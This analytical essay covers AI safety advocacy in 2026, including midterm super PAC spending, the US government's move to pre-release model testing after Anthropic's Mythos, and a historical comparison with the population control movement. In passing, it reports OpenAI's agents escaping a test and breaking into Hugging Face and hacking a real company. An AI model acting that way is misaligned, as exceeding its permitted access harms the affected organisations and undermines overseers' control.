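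The campaign's recruits are YouTube creators, including Mark Rober, with 83 million subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with nearly 26 million. The campaign advertises a combined audience of more than 300 million, but that total counts people who follow several channels more than once, and subscribers have not necessarily signed anything. The creators' reasons vary, with one citing OpenAI's agents hacking a real company, another the environment, and a third misinformation. Signatories give a postal code so that the Center for AI Safety can send their names to their own representatives. The advocates of 2023 had no comparable way to show a politician how many constituents agreed with them.

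It is harder to tell whether street protest grew. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, does not seem to have a published record of its demonstrations of the kind that Eisinger and Jung compiled. The protests that drew most attention in 2026 were local ones against data centres, such as one in October outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey. People had many reasons to oppose a large building near their homes, whether or not they had a view about losing control of AI.

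The timing fits the theory only loosely. Advocates lost access to the White House in January 2025, but most campaigns aimed at ordinary people date from 2026, when the administration was again taking an interest in dangerous models. Meyer found that the American movement against nuclear weapons fell quiet when a president embraced its aims, but Team Human started within about two weeks of Trump's agreement with the leading AI companies on voluntary commitments. One explanation is that the White House was negotiating with companies without restoring advocates' access, so people who wanted a slowdown still had to find another way to be heard.

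### Opponents with money

The move into elections had a different cause. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor.

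A rival network, Public First, formed some months later to counter it and to support stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Public First's donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a linked nonprofit but barred it from spending the money on elections. Because Public First was a response to an organised opponent with money, it might well have formed even if Biden's party had kept the White House.

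Advocates of regulation outspent the industry on the 2026 elections, by one count. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $72.3 million in spending by AI committees, with about $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from committees that wanted more regulation. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter. That month Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

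The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Industry donors defeated Bores, whom they had singled out, but it is doubtful that they gained by it. Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres and Bores does not. An article republished by Encode AI, an advocacy group, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball as saying it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin is an ally of the cause, but if he is right, the attack helped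 make Bores a serious candidate.

The networks spent less in the November general election. The table shows selected races, mostly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Money from AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
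| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million, by different counts, for Darline Graham (mainly Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative ally of Leading the Future) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Alliance for a Better Future) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary (Leading the Future); $612,000 against her in the general election (Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation) | Buckhout won the primary, then lost |
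| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary (Public First) | Marques won the primary, then lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary (Public First) | Ricketts won |

### Reading the 2026 results

CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, with two primaries still to come, and that Public First had won everywhere except in New York. These win rates mean little, because a committee can raise its rate by backing people who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. Sledge calculated shortly before polling day that only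 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

The advocates' most impressive figure comes from Gage, who reports that all eleven candidates targeted by two pro-regulation groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost. But Democrats won control of Congress the same night, as Chow (2026) noted in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group that ran its advertisements against Republicans. It would probably have done well whatever it had said about AI. Guardrails Alliance's record is somewhat better evidence because it also ran advertisements against Democrats, but it had only five targets.

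Party also seems to have mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. Stan cites Fortune's finding that, in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI "boosters". They included Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, one of two candidates the Center for AI Policy had endorsed for promising to make AI safety a priority. It isn't possible to tell whether their views on AI hurt them without knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters.

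The two big networks also did little to test whether voters care about AI safety. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that their advertisements largely avoided the subject. The campaign of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, was a more direct test. He called AI the most important issue in the election, linked it to jobs and the cost of living, and proposed a ban on superintelligence. He won, which shows that a candidate can take this position and win a statewide race. But it was a strong year for Democrats, so his victory is weak evidence that the position helped him.

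Local ballot measures provide the clearest evidence, because voters were deciding a specific question instead of choosing a party. The data centre industry lost 40 of 41. These results are strong evidence of hostility to data centres in the places that voted, but those places were not a representative sample of the country, and the measures were not about the dangers of frontier models.

### Support and priority

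Polls have long found that most people say they want more regulation of AI when asked, but few rank it among the issues that decide their vote. This was already true in 2024, when a careful approach was popular in both parties but AI was not a leading concern in the election.

Support was clearly still broad in 2026. Ipsos found that more than 60 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI for economic stability and public safety, and wanted AI development to slow down, according to the news site techyes. Team Human cites a September poll by Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, in which 68 per cent backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The questions differ too much to show a trend since 2025, and advocates chose to publicise some of the polls.

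AI came to matter more to voters during 2026. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not definitively winning or losing on AI alone. In November, 56 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, thought AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear, because larger shares of voters named corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Their caution carries some weight because they were writing for the Center for AI Safety, which had reason to claim a victory.

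The gap between support and priority has therefore narrowed since 2024, though nobody can say by how much, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question in both elections. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres. Gallup had found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and data centres were among the most discussed topics of the campaign, so much of the 56 per cent probably reflects concern about electricity bills, land and jobs.

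### What advocates disagree about

Supporters of public campaigning think that officials can abandon a cause with little political risk when only experts care about it, as Trump did in 2025. Team Human tells visitors that governments will not act until they see how much the public cares. Some former staff of the Center for AI Policy add that AI was becoming partisan anyway, so staying out of politics would not have kept the issue neutral.

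Others fear that a mass movement will belong to one party, and that its influence will disappear whenever that party loses. The four candidates whom Curi named as possible members of a safety bloc in Congress are all Democrats, which is some evidence for this. But in Newsweek's ratings the two parties were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They were far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and Democrats 1.97. Trump supporters signed the Humans First letter, which is further evidence that safety itself has not yet become a Democratic cause. Advocates who use anger over data centres to win a larger public are therefore choosing the issue that divides the parties most.

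A second worry is that public campaigning may weaken trust in the advocates' experts. In 2023 the advocates' main advantage was that ministers and senators trusted the scientists they introduced. Team Human's site lists scams, faked videos and "killer robots" alongside extinction, and an opponent can use such a list to dismiss careful work on testing models. The damage is probably greater in Britain, where the government still takes advice from its own institute, than in Washington, where, as Leicht argued, reputations had already weakened the experts' claim to neutrality.

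Public campaigning has also exposed a disagreement that private briefings could leave unsettled. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a debate over whether advocates should persuade developers to stop making their models more capable, or try to keep the developers they consider most responsible in the lead. Advocates who want responsible developers to lead can work comfortably with Anthropic and accept its money, while those who want all developers to stop are asking governments to restrain Anthropic along with its rivals. In November, four groups asked a San Francisco court to freeze Anthropic's models.

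## The US government's return to testing models in 2026

While advocates were taking their case to voters, the Trump administration moved partway back towards a policy they had proposed in 2023. In June 2026 federal officials forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of a new one. This went further than Biden's order, which had only required companies to report on their models. Trump had revoked that order seventeen months earlier in the name of innovation.

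### Mythos and a postponed signing

The change began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company kept it from the public. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, explains why the model alarmed officials. A bank or hospital could use such a model to find and fix its own weak points, but an attacker could use it to freeze payments or take a hospital offline.

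Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, worried about the effect on banks. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), a newsletter from 18 June, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. The administration had been fighting the company since February, when the Defense Department labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional.

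The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had already called for model evaluations in 2025. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced voluntary agreements that gave its testing centre early access to models from several leading developers, according to the consultancy EY. Officials were also drafting an executive order that would have given the government access to a model for 90 days before its release.

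The White House planned a signing event for 21 May, and several companies were going to send executives, but Trump called it off. According to PBS News, he told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly taken calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had led White House AI policy until March. According to the Brennan Center, Sacks dropped his opposition once the review period fell from 90 days to 30. Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June without a ceremony.

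### What the June order asked of companies

The order gave three agencies 60 days to set up a testing arrangement: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had to build a classified test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together, and the early access was meant to help the partners protect critical infrastructure.

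Much of the press described this as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and that Trump set no limit on how long those partners could have a model to themselves. He also did not define who could be a trusted partner.

Much of the order concerned cyber defence. Agencies had to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute fixes. They also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive AI tools. The table compares the order's arrangement for frontier models with the one in Biden's order.

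| | Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Trump's Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, until Commerce set other conditions | NSA director's decision, using a test of a model's hacking ability |
| Duty | Companies had to report training plans, security measures and test results | None; companies may offer access for up to 30 days |
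| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No particular statute |
| Publicity | Threshold and reporting terms public; companies' reports confidential | Test classified; framework unpublished |
| Enforcement | Reports compulsory; no power to stop a release | None; Trump expressly ruled out a licensing requirement |

Trump's order was clearly weaker on paper than Biden's, but it was better in one respect. The NSA tests what a model can do, while Biden's officials had to go by the amount of computation used to train it. Kaplan's figures for Claude showed that a computing threshold can miss many capable models.

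But the NSA's test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could evade its developer's control, would not qualify unless it was also good at cyberattacks. Biden's definition had included all three dangers, but Trump's officials adopted only hacking, which they had just seen demonstrated.

### From voluntary tests to withdrawn models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. Lutnick imposed export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, the version that Anthropic offered to the public. His department told Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

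Amazon seems to have prompted the decision. Axios reported that the company, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had taken concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. The Brennan Center understood the worry to be a loophole in the restrictions meant to stop people from using the models to find software flaws. The danger may well have been real, but the government described it only vaguely.

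The 2 June order gave Commerce no more than a consulting role in testing. But Commerce officials took the strongest action of the summer before the NSA's test could have existed, using a power the order did not mention. Trump's promise of no licensing covered only the new testing arrangement and did not limit Commerce's other powers.

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman told users that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch. By 8 July the administration had approved a general release.

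The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. It describes OpenAI's agreement to the request as voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what the government did to Anthropic. The centre is a think tank close to the Democrats, but some on the right had reached the same view earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the June order an involuntary approval system on the day OpenAI announced its model.

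OpenAI probably complied only partly out of fear of the government. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own proposals for governing frontier models, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. OpenAI wanted the government to test models, so it had some reason to cooperate when officials asked.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, around their 60-day deadline. The White House had reviewed the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but then declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, observed that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, though many of its details were confidential. Trump's order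 had made the NSA's test secret, which is reasonable because attackers could learn from it. The order did not require secrecy for the framework, and the decision to withhold it came later. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release details of the framework in early November.

### Rival officials and a stalled Senate

By June the people who had designed Trump's hands-off policy were leaving. Sacks had stepped back, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to go by the end of the month. Axios reported that, among the officials who took their place, Lutnick had been out of favour but was suddenly at the centre of policy, and companies were taking their concerns to Bessent, although he did not oversee AI testing. It also reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross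 had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together.

The disagreements lasted through the summer. In early September, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI while it was divided at home. Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

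That month Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that the White House and its allies were now almost alone in insisting that AI should accelerate without government ground rules. Even Xi Jinping, China's leader, had taken a different position. Trump's statement was also hard to reconcile with what his officials had done to Anthropic in June.

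Senators of both parties were meanwhile working on a law. A draft under negotiation in mid-September would have legally required AI companies to take reasonable precautions, known as a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have overridden state laws, a provision most Democrats had refused to accept in the House's Great American AI Act. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, saw this as a sign of how worried members of Congress had become.

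The worry did not lead to a law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax agency.

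### The accord of 29 September

On the day Everett and Gold published their report, Trump gathered the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that commits companies to "four layers of controls and auditing". The layers include outside evaluators, independent oversight by company boards, and the companies' internal controls, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists.

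Trump called the accord "morally binding", so it has no legal force, and neither did the eight promises that companies made to Biden in 2023. The signatories left room for later "laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Outside auditors were an improvement on 2023, when the White House had no way to check whether companies kept their promises. The accord also gained deadlines, which many voluntary agreements never do. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

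The deadlines came from the task force on "super intelligence" that Trump had set up around the time of the accord. In October, Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force's job was to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The task force had produced a timetable within about two months, but only for commitments that companies had already accepted.

### Who had access this time

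Company heads had the best access. Altman and Demis Hassabis sat with Trump at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, where company heads discussed a global forum for AI standards with him. Anthropic was still trying to get the export controls lifted at the time. Amazon could take a complaint about a competitor to the Treasury secretary. Sacks could help delay an executive order by telephone after he had left his post.

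Trump's officials also built this access into the policy. Just Security notes that AI developers are the only outsiders the order names as partners in designing the framework, and that a law firm was soon advising companies to approach the agencies "proactively" if they wanted to become trusted partners. Smaller companies had more to lose from such an arrangement, because early access to a powerful model could give larger rivals a head start.

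Advocates were not involved in writing the White House's AI framework. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which thanked Trump for his efforts and urged him to release the framework, a request the signatories would not have needed to make if they had helped write it. Several senators had also written to the administration for information, so even some members of Congress did not know the terms.

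This is a narrower circle than in 2023, when Schumer's forums brought researchers and critics together with company heads. Tarrow argues that the losing side in a split among elites may look for outside support. Trump's officials were split, and Bessent gained from the trust of companies and infrastructure operators, but nothing in the reporting suggests that he or Cairncross turned to safety advocates. An opening of this kind is most useful to outsiders who have something a faction needs, as the companies did in 2026 because they had the models.

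### What changed the administration's mind

The best-supported explanation for the return to testing is the shock of a new capability. For fifteen months the administration had treated safety rules as a threat to innovation, but within weeks of the Mythos announcement its officials were drafting an order to review models. The order's scope matches the shock, since it concerns only hacking. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) also traces the earlier draft partly to Mythos. Biden's 2023 order had already named automated cyberattacks as a reason to watch powerful models, and Trump revoked it anyway, so a working model evidently persuaded officials more than a forecast had.

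The shock cannot explain everything that followed. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and by late September Basu was calling the run of AI safety failures the worst yet. These incidents came closer to the advocates' central fear than Mythos did, because the models acted in ways nobody had asked for. The government responded with an accord under which companies police themselves. It had been much tougher with Anthropic in June over a tool that foreign attackers might use.

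That difference fits the explanation that security officials drove the policy. They had the authority and the motive to deal with a weapon, and the June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models mattered. Four days later Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, and Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the two documents together as a more cautious, "custodial" approach. Bessent's part fits this explanation a little less well, because he came to the subject through banks and payment systems. These officials had also been in office throughout 2025 without obtaining anything similar, so they probably needed Mythos to win the argument.

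Companies influenced the details more than the change of direction. Anthropic raised the alarm about its own model, Mythos, and this might have looked like advertising if the British institute's tests had not found that the model's abilities were real. Sacks and other technology leaders helped cut the review period by two-thirds. Amazon's complaint apparently led to the export controls, which no company could have wanted as a general practice. Company heads had a great deal of influence but used it for different ends, and the industry as a whole did not design the resulting policy.

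Public concern is a weak explanation for the events of June but a better one for those of September. Polls had shown for years that most Americans wanted more regulation, and Trump had ignored them without political harm. He postponed the order despite the Humans First letter in May, which came from his own supporters. By September the midterm elections were weeks away, and members of Congress were responding to what Solender called panic. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control despite their warm welcome at the White House. Both Trump and the companies therefore had a reason to show voters an agreement. The evidence for this is mostly timing, and Trump had dismissed the need for action only days earlier.

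There is almost no evidence that safety advocates had direct influence in 2026, but they may have had more indirectly. Anthropic tested Mythos for dangerous abilities and held it back, as advocates had urged companies to do since before the Seoul summit. Without that practice, the company might have released the model and officials might have learned about it from the first attacks. The testing centre that signed agreements with developers in May existed because of the political opening in 2023. Whittlestone had told advocates to have proposals ready for a moment like Mythos. The government adopted something like their proposal, but it asked the companies and the security agencies to help write it.

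### Part of the policy, without the recognition

In Gamson's terms this looks like pre-emption. Advocates had wanted governments to examine powerful models before release, and the American government now examined at least some of them, without giving advocates a say. In September advocates also got a promise of outside auditors, which SB 1047 would have made compulsory in California. Their gain was partial because companies can still refuse, outsiders cannot see the results, and the test does not cover loss of control.

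Sunak's government had given British advocates roughly the reverse. Recognition without power over companies left the British institute unable to insist on seeing Anthropic's latest model. Advocates in Washington have the policy without the recognition, so they cannot know whether officials are testing for the wrong things, or correct them if they are.

The advocates' exclusion may also have made the policy easier to adopt. Their association with Biden counted against them, as Leicht had argued, and Burns had lost his post at the testing centre over his time at Anthropic. Republicans could accept pre-release testing as a matter of national security when it came from the Treasury and the NSA. This is only a guess about motives, but if it is right, advocates in Washington sometimes have to give up credit for a policy to get it adopted.

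Amodei is the hardest person to classify. Basu calls him the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development, and he signed the accord beside Trump. But he was there as the head of a company the government needed, and the administration had been in conflict with him for much of the year. His presence shows that someone who shared many of the advocates' concerns could gain access to the government if he also controlled one of the models.

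### Too few people and no written rules

Critics argue that officials were badly prepared for a problem others had seen coming. The Brennan Center points mainly to staffing. CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the new test, had lost a third of its workforce and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump. It had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since he took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The NSA had escaped deep cuts but had lost leaders in a political purge. The Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead government-wide work on AI. The White House was also losing staff, including Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy.

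Biden's order had started some of the missing work. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Treasury 150 days to publish advice for banks on managing the cybersecurity risks of AI, and it required the departments of Defense and Homeland Security to run pilot projects that used AI to find and repair flaws in government systems. If Trump's officials had completed Commerce's proposed rule on quarterly reports, they might have known that a model like Mythos was coming.

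The argument about information is weaker than it first appears. A company's plans for a training run do not show what the finished model will be able to do, and Anthropic told the government about Mythos though it had no duty to. The testing centre also appears to have examined one of the withdrawn models days before the export controls. Officials in June had a good deal of information, but they had not agreed how to decide what to do with it or who should decide.

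The Brennan Center points out these gaps, and its criticism is persuasive. Government testers and a developer might disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and even an agreed fix can take longer than 30 days. Trump's order did not settle what should happen if that period ended before testing was finished. Writing such rules takes time more than a large staff, and the administration could have started in 2025, when its own Action Plan called for evaluations.

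### Is case-by-case control worse than either alternative?

Many of the complaints came from people who had wanted less regulation. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported at the end of June that some in an industry that had "bet heavily" on Trump now missed the Biden approach. The main reason, given in the Foundation for American Innovation's post, was that nobody, including the administration itself, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

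Case-by-case control gives a company neither rules it can plan for and challenge in court, nor the freedom to decide for itself when a model is ready and be responsible for the result. Its best protection is a good relationship with the officials in charge. Foreign customers are also affected. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that abruptly taking the best American models away from all foreign users had made the government's own programme for exporting AI irrelevant.

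Discretion also makes it easier for officials to punish opponents. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly give his own party early access to a model, or hold back a product that competed with his family's investments. These cases are hypothetical, but the government had already tried to penalise Anthropic once that year. Allies of the administration deny that the Pentagon dispute influenced the export controls, but secrecy makes that denial impossible to check. Large companies may mind this discretion less than they claim. Just Security argues that firms confident of their influence can gain more from it than from a comprehensive law, and that the order continued Trump's usual way of governing.

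Case-by-case control had some advantages. Congress was deadlocked, while Commerce could act within days of hearing about a loophole. The delays were fairly short, at 19 days for Anthropic's models and about 12 for GPT-5.6, both within the order's 30-day period. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model.

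The critics therefore have a stronger case when case-by-case control is compared with regulation than when it is compared with doing nothing. Published rules could have allowed the same emergency action with less uncertainty and less room for favouritism. Whether the June controls were worse than no action depends on how dangerous the loophole was, and the government has not published enough for outsiders to judge.

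The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, provided that he discloses its use and companies can go to court. Trahan told Fortune that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither proposal.

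## The population control movement after it lost its allies in government, 1952–2025

AI safety advocates won most of their gains after 2023, so few of those gains have had to survive more than one change of officials. The population control movement has been through many such changes. From the early 1950s a small group of American academics, foundation officers and businessmen tried to persuade governments that rapid population growth would keep poor countries poor. Presidents of both parties took up the cause in the 1960s, but Ronald Reagan reversed much of American policy in 1984. The overseas birth control programme the movement had helped create lasted about forty more years, until Donald Trump's second administration ended almost all of it in 2025.

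Historians call the movement neo-Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Hodgson and Watkins (1997), in *Feminists and neo-Malthusians*, use "population control" for any movement that tries to change the size or make-up of a population. They credit feminists with the phrase now suggesting force. Most people in the movement seem to have wanted voluntary programmes, but some thought these would work too slowly to prevent disaster.

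### A small network wins over Washington

In 1952 John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a grandson of the oil magnate, called a meeting of experts in Williamsburg, Virginia, to discuss population growth in Asia. *Global Population Control*, published in the Catholic magazine New Oxford Review, describes the meeting as secret. Five months later Rockefeller became president of the new Population Council, which paid for research and advised governments. The Ford Foundation began funding population work the same year, and by 1961 foundation money had created seven university programmes to train specialists on the population problems of developing countries.

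Hodgson and Watkins, following another scholar, describe this as an attempt to build an "epistemic community" in Haas's sense. The experts' main allies were birth control campaigners, who wanted the same thing for a different reason. Margaret Sanger, who helped to found the International Planned Parenthood Federation in 1952, believed that women could not be free without contraception. Times Higher Education's 2008 review of Matthew Connelly's history *Fatal Misconception* mentions social Darwinists, racist eugenicists, public health advocates and feminists among those who came together in the movement.

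By the early 1960s the experts and campaigners had a standard way of persuading governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America to provide contraception. A foundation paid for some of a country's citizens to study demography in the United States, where they learned to see population growth as a crisis. Researchers then surveyed local people about contraception and used the answers to convince doubtful politicians that people wanted it. Finally, the national planned parenthood association opened a few private clinics to show that a public programme could work.

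The United States government took longer to persuade. In 1959 a committee chaired by William Draper, an investment banker and retired general, recommended that the country help others deal with rapid population growth. President Dwight Eisenhower rejected the recommendation. According to *Once Upon a Time* (2025), by PAI, an advocacy group that Draper later helped to found, Eisenhower agreed that population growth was a danger but thought birth control too controversial just before an election with a Catholic candidate.

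Lyndon Johnson was more willing. In January 1965 he promised to help deal with "the explosion in world population", and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) began its first family planning projects that year. Draper had been among those urging him to act, according to *50 Years of U.S. International Family Planning Assistance* (Lasher, 2015).

Congress soon moved faster than the agency. It earmarked $35 million for family planning abroad in the 1968 budget year and $50 million in 1969. A House committee said it wanted to stop officials from treating family planning as "a fringe operation", according to the *Editorial Note* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

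Richard Nixon, a Republican, sent Congress the first presidential message on population in 1969. The United Nations population fund began work the same year, and the United States supplied up to 40 per cent of its early budget. In 1970 Congress passed Title X, which pays for family planning clinics in the United States, and authorised $382 million over three years for services and research. The House approved it by 298 to 32. George H. W. Bush, then a Republican congressman from Texas, was one of its sponsors.

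By then the public agreed with the experts. In 1970, about 88 per cent of Americans thought the world had a population problem. *The Population Bomb*, published in 1968 by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, began by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s. It sold more than two million copies, though *A long fuse*, a historian's article in The Conversation, argues that its influence was brief and perhaps even harmful to the movement.

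### How allies became opponents

Nixon was the first important ally to pull back. He had created a commission on population, headed by Rockefeller, which in 1972 recommended that the country plan for a stable population, legalise abortion, and let minors get contraception without their parents' consent. Catholic leaders objected, and Nixon, who was running for re-election, disavowed the report that May. This did little immediate harm to population programmes, which already had budgets and supporters in Congress, and overseas population aid passed $100 million in 1974.

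A larger change came in January 1973, when the Supreme Court legalised abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. Many religious conservatives had given family planning little attention until then, but the growing anti-abortion movement now linked the two. Within the year Congress barred the use of foreign aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning. In 1980 the Republican platform opposed abortion and called for judges who respected "traditional family values". *Intended Consequences* (Critchlow, 2001) follows family planning policy from its beginnings, when experts successfully lobbied both parties, to its becoming one of the most bitterly partisan disputes in American politics.

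The movement was also losing support abroad. Its leaders had planned for governments to agree on the movement's programme at the UN's 1974 population conference in Bucharest. Leaders of developing countries replied that "development is the best contraceptive" and asked for more economic aid. Rockefeller announced at the conference that he now agreed with them, and the Population Council later did the same.

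The governments at Bucharest endorsed family planning, but as a right of couples to decide how many children to have. Few neo-Malthusians objected, since this answered the charge that rich countries were trying to limit the number of poor people. Hodgson and Watkins think the neo-Malthusians conceded more than they realised. If people have a right to choose their family size, a government has less justification for trying to influence the choice.

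A secret National Security Council study of 1974 named 13 countries, among them India, Brazil and Nigeria, where the United States had a strategic interest in slower population growth. It advised American officials to reduce suspicion of imperialism by repeatedly stressing their concern for individual rights and development.

India's sterilisation campaign did the most to discredit the movement. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an Emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her government set sterilisation targets, and officials who had to meet them pressed or forced poor men into having vasectomies. Officials counted about eight million sterilisations in the year to March 1977, roughly three times as many as the year before, but did not separate people who agreed from those who had no choice. Voters removed Gandhi from office that month. China later pressed pregnant women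 into having late abortions under its one-child policy.

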